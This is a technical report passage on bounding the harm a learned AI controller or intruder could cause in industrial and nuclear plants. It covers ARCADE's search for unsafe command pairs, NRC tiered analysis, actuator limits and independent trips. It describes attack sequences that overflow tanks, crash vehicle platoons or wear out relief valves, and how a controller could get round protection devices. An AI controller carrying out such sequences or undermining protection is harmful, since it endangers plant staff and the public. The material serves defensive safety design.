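Sandia National Laboratories, another US Department of Energy laboratory, is developing a search tool for nuclear reactors called the Advanced Reactor Cyber Analysis and Development Environment (ARCADE). *ARCADE Analysis Methods & Validation Pathway* (Hahn, Beauchaine and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software skips the intrusion, replaces the normal commands in a reactor simulator with harmful ones, and records what happens to the plant. Hahn and colleagues had intruders in mind, and skipped this step to save computing time and concentrate on the physics. The method also suits an analysis of a learned controller, since the controller doesn't have to break in.

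ARCADE takes its harmful commands from the four categories of unsafe control action in STPA:

| Category | Meaning | Example on the steam-heated vessel |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | Command given but not needed | Opening the steam valve when nothing is drawing steam |
| U2 | Command needed but not given | Leaving the steam valve open when demand stops |
| U3 | Command too early, too late or out of order | Opening the steam valve before the outlet |
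| U4 | Command stopped too soon or applied too long | Holding the steam valve fully open for an hour |

The user supplies a file that lists the plant's actuators, which ARCADE calls control surfaces, with the lowest and highest position of each. The file also lists the accident conditions, such as an average reactor coolant temperature of 580 kelvin or more. In the first round, ARCADE runs one simulation with each actuator forced to its lowest position, one with each forced to its highest, and one with no interference. It records every command that causes an accident and then drops it, because there is no point in adding to it.

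Later rounds combine the commands that remain. In the full design, some rounds also withhold, mistime or prolong commands, but only on actuators that moved in an earlier simulation, because withholding a command from a valve that would not have moved changes nothing.

To decide which combinations deserve a simulation, ARCADE adds up the disturbances that the single commands caused. If $y_0(t)$ is a reading in the undisturbed run, and $y_i(t)$ and $y_j(t)$ are the same reading under commands $i$ and $j$, the prediction for the pair is

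$$\hat{y}_{ij}(t) = y_0(t) + \big(y_i(t) - y_0(t)\big) + \big(y_j(t) - y_0(t)\big).$$

Suppose the coolant normally averages 570 kelvin, and at some moment one command has raised it by 6 kelvin and another by 5. The predicted average is 581 kelvin, which is over the limit, so ARCADE simulates the pair to check.

This shortcut is exact only if disturbances add up, and it fails badly where a plant has backups. If either of two cooling pumps can carry the full load, stopping one changes nothing, so each stop command has a disturbance of zero. The shortcut therefore predicts zero disturbance for stopping both, although that removes all the cooling. Engineers build in backups where a failure would be worst, so the shortcut is least reliable there.

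### The pilot on a simulated reactor

Hahn and colleagues tested ARCADE on Asherah, a simulator of a pressurised water reactor developed by the University of São Paulo. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the fuel to steam generators, and the steam drives a turbine. The pilot used only category U1, with each command held at an extreme.

Asherah has 35 actuators, which gives 70 single extreme commands. Of these, 17 caused an accident condition. The other 53 formed 1,358 pairs, of which 493 (36 per cent) caused an accident condition. Each command in those pairs was harmless by itself, so a checker that tested commands one at a time would have approved them all.

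The 1,358 pairs appear to be all that the rules allow. Fifty-three commands can form 1,378 pairs, and 20 of these evidently combined opposite extremes of the same actuator, which can't occur together. So the pilot probably didn't depend on the additive prediction. Hahn and colleagues could have measured how many of the 493 the prediction would have caught, but they don't report that figure.

Leaving out the 17 harmful commands saved time but left 1,022 possible pairs untested, and some of those pairs may be worse than anything in the results. A command that on its own only overfills the condenser, where spent steam turns back into water, might damage the reactor when combined with another. When designers fix one of the 17 so that it is harmless alone, it has to be tested in pairs.

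Hahn (2026), in *ARCADE & Tier 1 Analysis*, describes one such fix. An intruder could cause harm by sending a single command to open the relief valve on the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the reactor's water under pressure. The team added a rupture disc, a plate that bursts at a set pressure, in line with the valve. Opening the valve by command then released nothing, but a real overpressure would still burst the disc. In a repeat simulation, the command no longer caused harm, though Hahn cautions that the change may not suit the plant's operating needs.

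### One pair, from command to breach

The log that Hahn and colleagues print includes a pair that sets a pump's on/off command and the turbine bypass valve to their upper limits. The bypass valve lets steam go around the turbine. The sample settings published with the log start the commands 605 seconds into the simulation. If the pilot used the same settings, the pair had these effects:

| Reading | Limit | Most extreme value | Time after the commands |
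|---|---|---|---|
| Average reactor coolant temperature | Below 580 K | 680 K | 112 seconds |
| Condenser pressure | Below 6,760 Pa | 7,768 Pa | 115 seconds |
| Pressure in steam generator 2 | Below 8.97 MPa | 14.46 MPa | 163 seconds |
| Water level in steam generator 1 | Above 12 m | 8.2 m | 219 seconds |

ARCADE logs when a reading reached its most extreme value, not when it crossed its limit. The coolant therefore passed 580 kelvin in less than 112 seconds, so operators would have had under two minutes to react. Hahn and colleagues want to use ARCADE to work out how long operators have to react, which would require the time of the crossing.

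A real reactor would probably have stopped this sequence. Automatic trips shut a reactor down when important readings leave their range, and safety valves on the steam generators open well before the pressure gets 60 per cent above its limit. Hahn and colleagues don't say whether the simulation included either. In a later account, Hahn says that Asherah isn't a qualified plant simulator and lacks some of a real plant's controllers and alarms. ARCADE also overrides the simulator's own commands to whatever it attacks, so a trip that works through the same actuator could fail. The pressure of 14.46 megapascals suggests that the protection was either missing or overridden.

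The 493 pairs are therefore best read as combinations that could do harm if automatic protection doesn't act. Assuming that it doesn't act may be reasonable for an intruder who has also defeated the trips, but it is too pessimistic for a learned controller with no connection to the trip system. An analyst could run the search twice, once with the independent trips working and once without any protection that shares a sensor, computer or actuator with the controller.

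### What the search would miss

The results also depend on which limits the user lists. The pilot used eight, taken from published work on detecting anomalies in nuclear plants. Two concern the condenser, where a failure would cost money but might pose no radiological danger. None covers the pressure of the water around the reactor.

This omission probably explains why the pilot found that the pressurizer's heaters hardly affect safety. Hahn and colleagues reached that conclusion by counting how often each actuator took part in a harmful combination. But the obvious danger of the heaters is too much pressure. *Using the Information Harm Triangle to Model Sequences of Unsafe Control Actions* (Maccarone, Hahn and Rowland, 2023) describes an attack that keeps the same kind of heaters on until the pressure exceeds what the pressurizer's fittings can hold. The pilot had no limit that such an attack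 would break directly.

That would matter less if engineers used the counts only to decide where to look first. Hahn and colleagues also want to use them to save money by reducing security on components that have no link to a severe accident. They say this needs a definitive finding, but a search that found nothing doesn't provide one.

They write that the search "uncovered all accident pathways" in Asherah, but in the pilot this means only single commands and permitted pairs, at their extremes, in one category, against eight limits and in a limited time. They also call the method probabilistically complete, meaning that every later round keeps some chance of trying any permitted command at any time, so a search that ran forever would find every dangerous sequence. But the algorithm they publish has no random step, drops sequences whose disturbance is too small, and stops at a depth that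 the user sets.

Even with a random step, the guarantee would give little assurance about a finite search. If one in a million possible sequences were dangerous, 1,428 random trials, as many as the pilot ran, would have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding none of them. Hahn and colleagues plan to check ARCADE against an exhaustive search of all combinations up to a fixed depth, on several types of advanced reactor, but Hahn still listed that validation as future work in May 2026. At that point ARCADE could search category U1 and activate U2 commands, but could not yet handle the two categories that involve timing.

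Search time grows quickly with the number of commands in a combination. The pilot's server took about 48 hours to test the pairs, or 28 pairs an hour. Asherah has up to 52,360 combinations of three extreme commands, which would take 11 weeks at that rate. Hahn notes that there are about 75 million ways to choose five actuators from 100, which would take roughly 300 years. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) considers the space of possible attacks too large to search exhaustively, so ARCADE tries to follow only promising combinations.

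### From fixed commands to a policy

A learned controller's authority list could serve almost directly as ARCADE's input file. The chiller controller that Luo and colleagues ran could write 12 quantities, which would give 24 extreme commands and at most 264 pairs. Testing them at the pilot's speed would take less than ten hours. But the 493 harmful pairs on Asherah don't apply to any learned controller, because few owners would let one set all 35 actuators of a reactor, including the relief valve.

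The pilot's use of fixed commands is the more serious limitation. It drove each actuator to an extreme from a steady state, whereas a policy can issue a new command every few minutes and choose it based on the plant's readings.

A search can miss command sequences that get around the five-minute limit on the vessel's steam valve. One full opening adds 83 kilograms of steam, far short of the 250 that would burst the vessel. But if the controller repeats a six-minute cycle of opening the valve fully and then easing it back, the surplus steam passes 250 kilograms during the fourth opening. That takes seven commands to a single valve. ARCADE's published pairing rule never gives the same actuator two commands, so searching longer sequences under that rule wouldn't find this one.

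The worst values aren't always the extremes. For example, the skip frequency that a motor drive has to avoid can lie in the middle of its range. Hahn and colleagues doubted that testing intermediate values would reveal many more threats, though Hahn's 2026 account describes a search that sweeps the whole physical range. Hahn and colleagues also list oscillating commands as a later addition. These would be needed for a controller that constantly moves a valve back and forth.

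The search could also start from worse conditions than a steady state, because a learned controller will be in service during start-ups and upsets, and while a relief valve is out for repair. One way to look for bad timing is to train an attacker against the simulator, as Haroon and colleagues did with their pendulum and drone. If the trained attacker fails, that doesn't prove that no harmful sequence exists.

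### Does timing make the harm worse?

Maccarone and colleagues tested the timing of two unsafe commands on Asherah in 2023, before ARCADE could search automatically. One command slowed a reactor coolant pump that should have kept its speed, and the other froze a steam valve in position. The researchers then tracked the pressure in a steam generator, which is normally 6.4 megapascals.

| Commands | Lowest pressure | Time from the start |
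|---|---|---|
| Pump only | 0 MPa | 1,360 seconds |
| Valve only | 5.6 MPa | 267 seconds |
| Both at once | 0 MPa | 1,412 seconds |
| Pump, then valve 900 seconds later | 0 MPa | 1,360 seconds |

They emphasise that the pressure fell, on average, more than twice as fast after the second command in the staggered case as it did when both commands started together. This is weaker evidence that timing matters than it sounds. The pump command alone fully depressurised the steam generator in the same 1,360 seconds, so freezing the valve later apparently added nothing, and freezing it at the start slowed the fall slightly.

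The experiment also shows how the additive prediction can fail. Subtracting drops of 6.4 and 0.8 megapascals from a starting pressure of 6.4 gives a negative pressure, which is impossible. ARCADE's pilot, with sample settings that end each run 295 seconds after the commands, would have stopped long before the pressure reached zero. Its limits for steam generator pressure also covered only high values, although a low water level or a hot reactor might have revealed the same fault.

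Maccarone and colleagues used these runs to develop the **Information Harm Triangle**, which separates two kinds of harm. Data harm is the corruption of digital information, and it is the only kind an attacker can cause directly. Physical information harm is the deviation of the plant from its proper state. An unsafe control action converts data harm into physical information harm. The two harms form the perpendicular sides of a right-angled triangle because a defence can limit either without affecting the other. In the heater attack, for example, the intruder also falsifies the operators' display. Preventing the intruder from recording the data needed to do so limits data harm, and a relief valve limits physical information harm.

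Data harm here is the harm of one false setpoint multiplied by how often the controller runs and how long the falsification lasts. By this measure, starting both commands together required 59 per cent more data harm than staggering them to cause the same loss of pressure.

The data side of the triangle mostly does not apply when the adversary is a learned controller. If its policy opens a valve at the wrong moment, nobody has falsified anything, and the command on the network is the one the controller computed. An analyst could measure data harm as the difference between that command and what a sound controller would have sent, but nobody has that reference on a plant where the learned controller has replaced the old one. Defences that protect data would still help against an intruder who falsifies the controller's readings, but only defences on the physical side help against the policy itself.

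### The regulator's three tiers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes a similar analysis in its guidance. In March 2026 it issued the final Regulatory Guide 5.96, *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), for plants that use a new licensing route open to any type of reactor. The guide describes one acceptable method and lets owners use others. A draft revision from June 2026, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), would extend the guide to plants on the two older routes.

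The method, known as tiered cyber analysis, stops at the first tier where analysts can show that a cyberattack can't cause an unacceptable consequence, such as a release of radiation above the permitted dose. In tier 1, they check whether the plant's design prevents such a consequence. In tier 2, they look for ways to deny the adversary access, for example with a data link that physically works in only one direction. Tier 3 adds active security, including detection and response. ARCADE is meant for tier 1.

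Rowland, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Regulations, Design and Licensing*, describe the tier 1 adversary as "omnipotent, omniscient, and ever-present" and able to change any digital information at will. This is close to the policy-as-adversary assumption but harsher in one respect, since a learned controller can change only what it can reach through its interface.

Against such an adversary, the NRC gives credit to passive features and structures, analogue systems and independent protection layers. Rowland and colleagues give pressure relief valves and pump speed limiters as examples of such layers, provided they aren't digital. They also count physical effects that counteract an attack, such as a reactor shutting itself down by design as it heats up. The NRC gives this credit only if nobody relies on digital equipment to maintain these features, because a compromised calibration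 tool could set an analogue device wrongly. A learned system that schedules or adjusts calibration would raise the same problem even without an intruder.

The NRC's test is also narrower than the pilot's. If a cyberattack makes a safety system act as designed, without leading to radiological sabotage, the guide doesn't count that as an adverse impact. Many of the 493 pairs might not meet this test if the simulation had working trips.

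Tier 1 can start from a plant's existing accident analyses, but the guide also asks for accidents that only a cyberattack could cause. Clark and Rowland (2021), in *Safety and Security Defense-in-Depth for Nuclear Power Plants*, explain why the existing analyses may not be enough. These analyses assume that safety systems respond in a certain order, which a saboteur could change. They also cover a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, but not an event that triggers all the emergency cooling functions at once. A learned controller could also change the order by mistake if it had authority over the systems involved.

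The method stops fitting a learned controller at tier 2. A scenario that survives tier 1 passes to tier 2, where a one-way link may keep an intruder from sending any commands. A closed-loop controller must send commands to work, so its surviving scenarios have to go back to the designers, who can reduce the controller's authority or change the plant.

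## Limits set by physics and equipment size

Designers can often limit the harm a controller's commands can cause by fitting smaller equipment. A 128 kW heater can't deliver 300 kW, whatever sequence of commands it receives. An analyst can work out many of these limits by hand because they depend on the equipment's maximum output, not on the order of the commands.

### An oil tank and its heater

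A tank holds 5,000 kg of oil that must stay under 180 °C. It takes 2.1 kJ to warm a kilogram of this oil by one degree, so it takes 10,500 kJ to warm the whole tank by one degree. The air around the tank is at 20 °C, and the tank loses 0.8 kW to it for every degree that the oil is hotter than the air. If $P$ is the heater's output in kilowatts and $T$ the oil temperature, then

$$10{,}500\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - 0.8\,(T - 20).$$

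The oil warms up as long as the heater supplies more than the tank loses. The loss grows with the temperature, so the highest temperature that any controller can hold is the one at which the loss equals the heater's full output:

$$T_{\max} = 20 + \frac{P_{\max}}{0.8}.$$

For a 300 kW heater this is 395 °C. If the controller turns that heater fully on when the oil is at 120 °C, the oil passes 180 °C after

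$$t = \frac{10{,}500}{0.8}\,\ln\frac{395-120}{395-180} \approx 3{,}230 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 54 minutes. For a 128 kW heater $T_{\max}$ is exactly 180 °C, so oil that starts below this temperature gets ever closer to it but never passes it. A cleverer sequence of commands doesn't help the controller, because switching the heater off for a while only lets the oil cool.

Suppose that a fan blowing air over the tank causes half of the heat loss, and that the controller can stop it. With the fan off, the loss drops to 0.4 kW per degree, and the same 128 kW heater drives the tank toward 340 °C.

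| Heater | Heat loss | Temperature it tends to | Time from 120 to 180 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kW | 0.8 kW per degree | 395 °C | 54 minutes |
| 128 kW | 0.8 kW per degree | 180 °C | Never gets there |
| 128 kW | 0.4 kW per degree | 340 °C | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| 64 kW | 0.4 kW per degree | 180 °C | Never gets there |

The heater is no larger than before, but the limit also depended on heat loss, which the controller could change. A physical limit is reliable only if the controller cannot change the conditions that the limit depends on.

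The final oil temperature also depends on conditions that nobody commands. On a 35 °C day, the 128 kW heater brings the oil toward 195 °C, so the analyst should use the hottest air that the site can expect. Other heat sources also raise the final temperature. Even without the hot weather, a circulation pump that puts 5 kW into the oil raises it to 186 °C. The equation also assumes that all the oil is at one temperature, but the oil touching the heating element is hotter than the rest, and the controller may be able to increase the difference by stopping the stirrer.

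The owner could fit a 64 kW heater, which is safe even with the fan off. But with the fan on, that heater can't get the oil above 100 °C, so it won't work if the process needs 120 °C. It's cheaper to remove the controller's ability to switch off the fan, for example by wiring the fan to run whenever the heater has power. The fan might still break down, but ordinary hazard analysis already covers that. Even the 128 kW heater takes 3 hours 35 minutes to warm the oil from 20 to 120 °C, compared with 68 minutes for the 300 kW heater.

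### What other equipment can limit

The same reasoning applies to most plant equipment.

| Source of the limit | What it limits | What the controller must not be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Pump head | The pressure that a pump can produce | Pump speed, inlet pressure |
| Heater power | The final temperature | Heat loss, other heat sources |
| Valve stroke | The flow through a fully open valve | Supply pressure, the mechanical stop |
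| Pipe bore | The flow through a pipe or a fixed orifice | Supply pressure, bypass lines |
| Stored inventory | The total amount that can enter or escape | Refilling |
| Thermal inertia | How fast the temperature changes | The amount of liquid in the tank |

A pump with a maximum head of 50 metres can raise water by that height at most, so it adds about 4.9 bar against a closed valve. But head rises with the square of the pump's speed, so if the controller can run the motor 20 per cent above its rated speed, the pump can add about 7 bar. The analyst should check the pipework against that figure.

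The limit on the steam-heated vessel also depends on supply pressure. At a fixed steam-line pressure, a mechanical stop limits flow through the steam valve to 1.8 tonnes an hour, below the relief valve's capacity of 2. Steam flow through a given opening rises at least in proportion to supply pressure, so a controller that can also raise the boiler pressure by 20 per cent could send in about 2.2 tonnes an hour. The proof that no command sequence can build up a surplus then fails, even though the stop is unchanged.

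Limiting stored inventory is a good way to limit a controller's cumulative authority. If a feed tank holds 500 kg of a reactive chemical, the controller can't add more than 500 kg, however it divides up the doses. Unlike a software limit that resets after each command, this limit lasts until the tank is refilled. Refilling therefore has to be a person's job, or at least something the controller can't do.

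Thermal inertia gives people time to respond, though it doesn't lower the final temperature. Even if the oil tank lost no heat, a 300 kW heater would need 35 minutes to warm its 5,000 kg of oil from 120 to 180 °C. The controller can't shorten this minimum by changing the fan, but if it could drain half the oil first, the minimum would fall to under 18 minutes.

### Choosing actuator limits for several tanks at once

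One formula is enough to work out how small the actuator must be for a single tank, but the calculation is harder when several tanks or machines affect each other. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) gives a way to do it, and *DARIA* (Giraldo, Kafash and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a design method. Both papers are about intruders, but their results also apply to a learned controller because the mathematics allows for an adversary that can send any command at any time, within the physical range of the actuators.

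DARIA describes the plant by a linear model, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Ba_t$, where $x_t$ lists how far each quantity is from its normal value and $a_t$ lists how far the adversary has moved each actuator from its normal setting. The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the plant's dynamics. A state is dangerous if some quantity, or a weighted sum of several, passes a threshold. The plant is secure if no sequence of commands leads to a dangerous state, which is almost the same as the pass condition for a controller under the policy-as-adversary assumption.

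The method has three steps:

1. An optimiser searches for a command sequence that reaches a dangerous state.
2. A second calculation finds an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of plant states, that contains the whole reachable set. If it touches no dangerous state, the plant is secure.
3. If the ellipsoid does touch a dangerous state, a third calculation finds the widest actuator limits for which it wouldn't.

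The ellipsoid consists of all states with $V(x) = x^{\mathsf T}Px \le 1$, where the matrix $P$ sets its shape. Let $m$ be the number of actuators and $\gamma_i$ the square of the largest permitted movement of actuator $i$. The calculation looks for a $P$ and a number $a$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every state and every command,

$$V(Ax + Bu) \;\le\; a\,V(x) + \frac{1-a}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{u_i^2}{\gamma_i}.$$

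No actuator can exceed its limit, so each term in the sum is at most 1 and the sum is at most $m$. If $V(x)$ is at most 1 now, the right-hand side is at most $a + (1-a) = 1$, so $V$ is also at most 1 at the next step. A plant that starts inside the ellipsoid therefore never leaves it, however long the attack lasts. For the oil tank with a 128 kW heater, the ellipsoid is the range from 20 to 180 °C.

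In the third step, the optimiser minimises the sum of the $1/\gamma_i$ while keeping the ellipsoid clear of the dangerous states. Smaller values of $1/\gamma_i$ mean wider limits, so the design restricts the actuators as little as possible. The cuts needn't be equal. In a small two-actuator example, Kafash and colleagues had to reduce one actuator's range by only 3 per cent and the other's by 28 per cent.

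Giraldo and colleagues first tried DARIA on a simulation of four connected water tanks, each 20 cm tall. Two pumps feed them, and each pump supplies one lower tank directly and the other lower tank through an upper one. With pumps that accepted 0 to 12 volts, a constant false offset on the commands made a tank overflow, and so did an attack that the optimiser had designed. Random commands and falsified sensor readings didn't. DARIA then gave the following limits:

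| | Normal setting | Original range | Range under DARIA | Share of the range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 | 8.6 V | 0 to 12 V | 7.1 to 10.1 V | 25% |
| Pump 2 | 3.2 V | 0 to 12 V | 1.6 to 4.9 V | 28% |

With these limits none of the four attacks caused an overflow, and the ellipsoid shows that no other attack on the linear model could.

The linear model is only approximate, because the flow out of a hole in a tank grows with the square root of the water's depth. The worst an adversary can do to the first tank is to hold both pumps at their upper limits, since extra pumping never lowers a level. With the dimensions that Giraldo and colleagues publish, the water then reaches 19.0 cm under the linear model and 19.9 cm under the square-root law, which leaves less than a millimetre to spare in a 20 cm tank. Limits 15 per cent wider would still be safe according to the linear model, but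 the tank would overflow. The design is safe because the ellipsoid happens to exceed the reachable set by enough to cover the model's error. Giraldo and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is valid only near the normal operating point, and suggest using several models for plants that move between operating points.

The lost performance is harder to judge. Giraldo and colleagues say that tighter limits can make a plant respond sluggishly, but that this wasn't an issue in their two cases. They give no measurements. The table suggests a real performance loss, since both pumps lose about three-quarters of their range, pump 1 can no longer stop, and neither pump can empty the tanks. The method sets lower limits because it treats movements up and down alike, but they don't help prevent overflow. An owner worried only about overflow could drop them and keep the upper limits.

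The second case is a platoon of four vehicles driving in a line, 2 metres apart. Each vehicle has an on-board controller that keeps its distance from the next. The adversary can add acceleration or braking to the first and last vehicles, and its goal is to make the middle two collide.

- At up to 4 m/s², the adversary brakes the first vehicle and accelerates the last one, and the crash comes in about 2 seconds.
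- At up to 2.3 m/s², that simple attack fails however long it lasts. But the optimiser found an attack that accelerates, brakes and accelerates again, and the resulting wave made the middle vehicles collide within 8 seconds.
- At up to 1.58 m/s², the method proves that no sequence causes a collision.

A search that holds each actuator at an extreme, as ARCADE's pilot did, would probably have missed the wave in the second attack. A learned controller that tends to oscillate might produce such a wave even if no one designed it to. The third result depends on the distance-keeping controllers, which the adversary in this example can't reach. If one learned system ran both the accelerations and the distance-keeping, the limit of 1.58 m/s² would prove nothing.

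An owner can build DARIA's limits into the actuator or write them in software. Giraldo and colleagues consider limits that tighten only after someone detects an attack, or only as the plant nears a dangerous state, which would reduce performance less. They warn that a software limit could become a target. Later work has mostly used software. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) uses similar ellipsoids to design a filter that sits between the commands and the actuators. *Control Barrier Function-Based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that detects attacks that threaten safety and then switches to a recovery controller, and proves that the detector misses none of these attacks. Both methods may reduce performance less than a smaller pump would, but as programmable safety filters they could also become targets.

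### Proving a water plant safe against one bad actuator

Most real plants also have valves that switch and pumps that start and stop, which a single linear model can't represent. *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Castellanos, Maghenem and colleagues, 2023) studies such a plant, the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore. The testbed purifies five gallons of drinking water a minute, according to *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017). Water passes through three tanks in sequence. Each tank has a motorised valve that lets water in, a pump that sends water on, and a PLC that runs both. In the paper, the adversary controls one actuator and can send it any commands at any time.

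The original programs kept all three tank levels within bounds when nobody interfered. But pump 3 ran constantly, whatever the level in tank 3. If the adversary stopped pump 2, which supplies tank 3, the level fell by 0.15 mm a second. At that rate, it takes about five and a half minutes to fall from 800 mm, the bottom of the normal range, to the unsafe level of 750 mm. Tank 2 ran low in the same way if the adversary stopped pump 1. When Castellanos and colleagues tried both attacks on the real plant, the levels fell below the unsafe line.

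The repair needed only a few lines of code. Pump 3 now stops when tank 3, which it draws from, reaches its lower limit, and pump 2 does the same for tank 2. Cutting off the supply can therefore stop production but can't drain a tank. With the new programs, the same attacks no longer brought the levels down to the unsafe line.

Castellanos and colleagues used a barrier function to show that other attacks would fail too. A barrier function is a number $B$ that is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every starting state. If no command can push $B$ from zero to a positive value, the plant never becomes unsafe. For the oil tank, $B = T - 180$ would work. Just above 180 °C the tank loses more than 128 kW, so a 128 kW heater can't make $B$ rise, and this one check proves that the tank always stays safe.

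The proof for the water plant has to be longer because the valves take 7 to 9 seconds to open or close, and the water level keeps changing during that time. The proof therefore allows the water in tanks 2 and 3 to rise a little over 8 mm above its normal range.

The proof covers three pumps and two of the three inlet valves, but not the inlet valve of tank 1. If the adversary holds that valve open, water enters about twice as fast as pump 1 can remove it, and the level rises about 25 mm a minute even while the pump runs. No change to the programs can then prevent an overflow. Castellanos and colleagues say the plant would need a physical redesign to match the inflow to what the pump can remove.

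That probably wouldn't be enough, because pump 1 stops whenever tank 2 is full, and water would keep flowing into tank 1. To be safe at all times, the inlet would have to admit no more water than the whole plant uses on average, or tank 1 would need an overflow pipe.

Two or more compromised actuators also defeat the new programs. If the adversary stops pump 2 and keeps pump 3 running, tank 3 runs dry whatever the PLC's logic. Learned controllers often write to many actuators. The chiller controller that Luo and colleagues ran wrote 12 quantities, so a guarantee against one compromised actuator would cover little of what it could do. The guarantee is more useful if the learned controller sends requests to the PLCs and the PLCs apply their own rules before they act. In one test, a PLC did not start a pump because the valve after it was shut, and the researchers had to rewrite the PLC's code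 to continue the attack. A learned controller without access to that code would have been blocked too.

The proof took several months for a plant with three tanks. Castellanos and colleagues think the approach suits systems with roughly 20 to 50 sensors and actuators, but not systems with hundreds, such as a power grid.

### Plants that are dangerous when left alone

Small actuators help only if the plant stays safe without commands. Kafash and colleagues point out that if a plant is unstable without control, no limit on the actuators can bound its reachable set. If an uncorrected disturbance grows by 5 per cent a step, it doubles in about 14 steps, so a controller can cause an accident by doing nothing. A smaller actuator may even make things worse, because it also limits any attempt to recover the plant. Giraldo and colleagues write that their method can always find safe limits, since limits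 of zero would keep the plant where it is. This is true of the water tanks, but not of an inverted pendulum or a chemical reactor that makes heat faster than it can lose it.

A nuclear reactor has a milder form of the problem. Its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at about 6 per cent of full power at first and about 1 per cent after an hour or so. In a large reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power, 1 per cent is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. No command can switch this heat off, so the plant has to keep removing it.

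In a conventional pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water through the core. If the pumps stop, the protection system drops the control rods within seconds. Heavy flywheels keep the pumps turning briefly, and then some water keeps circulating because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. This is usually enough to cool the core if the rods drop and the steam generators still receive water, but a controller with enough authority could prevent both. Hahn and colleagues found that the coolant pumps and the pressuriser were the most critical equipment in their simulated reactor when they counted only the harmful command combinations that overheated the fuel.

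Engineers have designed some gas-cooled reactors so that they need neither pumps nor rods to survive a loss of cooling. One example is the HTR-PM in China, a plant with two reactors that helium cools. Three features of its design do most of the work:

- As the fuel gets hotter, the uranium in it absorbs more neutrons without splitting, and the chain reaction dies down by itself.
- Ceramic coatings around the tiny grains of fuel hold in the radioactive material up to about 1,600 °C.
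- The core is tall and narrow and produces little heat for its size, so the remaining heat can escape through the vessel wall before the fuel gets that hot.

In 2023, engineers cut the power to the cooling systems of two reactors while each was running at 200 megawatts, and both cooled down without help.

The designers got this result much as an owner would by fitting a smaller heater to the oil tank. The temperature stops rising when heat escapes as fast as the fuel still produces it, and they kept that production low by limiting each reactor to 250 megawatts of heat. A large conventional reactor produces more than ten times as much in a smaller vessel.

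Here too, the limit holds only under certain conditions. Pulling out control rods adds power, so the analyst has to know how many a controller could withdraw and how fast. Water that leaks from the steam generator into the core can speed up the chain reaction and corrode the hot graphite. Panels of water pipes around the vessel carry away the heat that leaves it. If a learned controller could shut off those panels, the analyst would have to treat them like the fan on the oil tank.

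## Protection that the controller cannot command

A plant can't always use smaller equipment. If the oil tank has to warm up quickly, it needs the 300 kW heater, and its safety then depends on a device that acts when the oil gets too hot. The analyst can count on such a device only as far as it is independent of the controller. Four questions test that independence:

- **Can the controller write to the device?** This includes its trip point, its bypass switch and any computer that can reprogram it.
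- **Can the controller change what the device senses?** It might share a sensor with the device, or alter the conditions around the device's own sensor.
- **Can the controller change the device's condition or testing?** It might wear the device out, or postpone the test that would reveal a fault.
- **Can the controller change how often the device is needed?** This corresponds to a design rule in Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, that a failing control system shouldn't place more demands on the protection than its designers expected.

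The relief valve on the steam-heated vessel does not accept commands. Pressure acts directly on its disc, so false readings cannot affect it, but a controller able to close a valve between it and the vessel could cut it off. The relief valve is more vulnerable to frequent opening, which may make it leak. The alumina plant's staff disabled theirs for that reason. A controller that repeatedly raises the pressure to 16 bar could therefore make the relief valve leak or lead staff to disable it.

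A **hardwired trip** uses a relay to cut the power to a heater or valve when the signal from its own sensor passes a fixed value. On the oil tank, the trip could disconnect the heater at 175 °C. The controller can't write to the trip, but if it can stop the stirrer, the oil around the sensor may be cooler than the oil at the heating element, and the trip would then act late even though its sensor is accurate.

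A **programmable safety instrumented system** is a computer, so its independence from the controller depends on how the owner has connected it. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, describes designs in which the control code and the safety code run on the same processor, and others in which engineers change both programs from a shared engineering workstation. It warns that sharing makes independence harder to demonstrate. In 2017 intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant used an engineering workstation to load their own code into the safety controllers. An AI agent with permission to edit control programs on a shared workstation could have similar access.

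A **software clamp** is code that reduces any command above a limit to that limit. Like the hotel's rate limit, it constrains a neural network that only outputs a valve position, but not an intruder on the gateway or a faulty update. Lampe and Gold note that data fields in a controller may be both readable and writable by default, and advise engineers to make a field read-only if nobody needs to write to it over the network. Making the clamp's limit read-only would stop a learned controller from raising it with an ordinary network message, but wouldn't stop someone who replaces the program. Lampe and Gold also warn that protective logic in software can itself be attacked.

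| Device | Write to it? | Change what it senses? | Change its condition or testing? | Change how often it is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | No | Only by isolating it from the vessel | Yes, through wear or a postponed test | Yes |
| Hardwired trip with its own sensor | No | Only by physical means, such as stopping a stirrer | Yes, if it influences calibration or test dates | Yes |
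| Programmable safety instrumented system | Depends on the network and workstation | Yes, if they share a sensor | Yes, if it influences updates, bypasses or test dates | Yes |
| Software clamp on the gateway | Not through valve commands, but an agent with file access could | Yes, if the clamp uses the controller's readings | Yes, through updates | Yes |

The last column is the same for every device because only smaller actuators or less authority can reduce the number of demands. The column on condition and testing is the easiest to overlook because the link often runs through people. HSE tells its inspectors to look for periodic tests that reveal undetected dangerous faults, and for controlled access to software functions. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* lists shared power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and staff among the links designers must consider. A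 learned system that schedules the tests belongs on that list too.

### From "hackable" to "commandable"

Process engineers already have a method that sorts safeguards in a similar way. Marszal (2016), in *Security process hazard analysis review*, describes how a team can reuse a plant's existing process hazard analysis (PHA). The Security PHA Review goes through the accidents in it one at a time:

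1. Could someone who has taken over the control systems make the cause happen? If not, the team moves on to the next accident.
2. Could that person also defeat every safeguard? If even one safeguard is out of reach, the team moves on.
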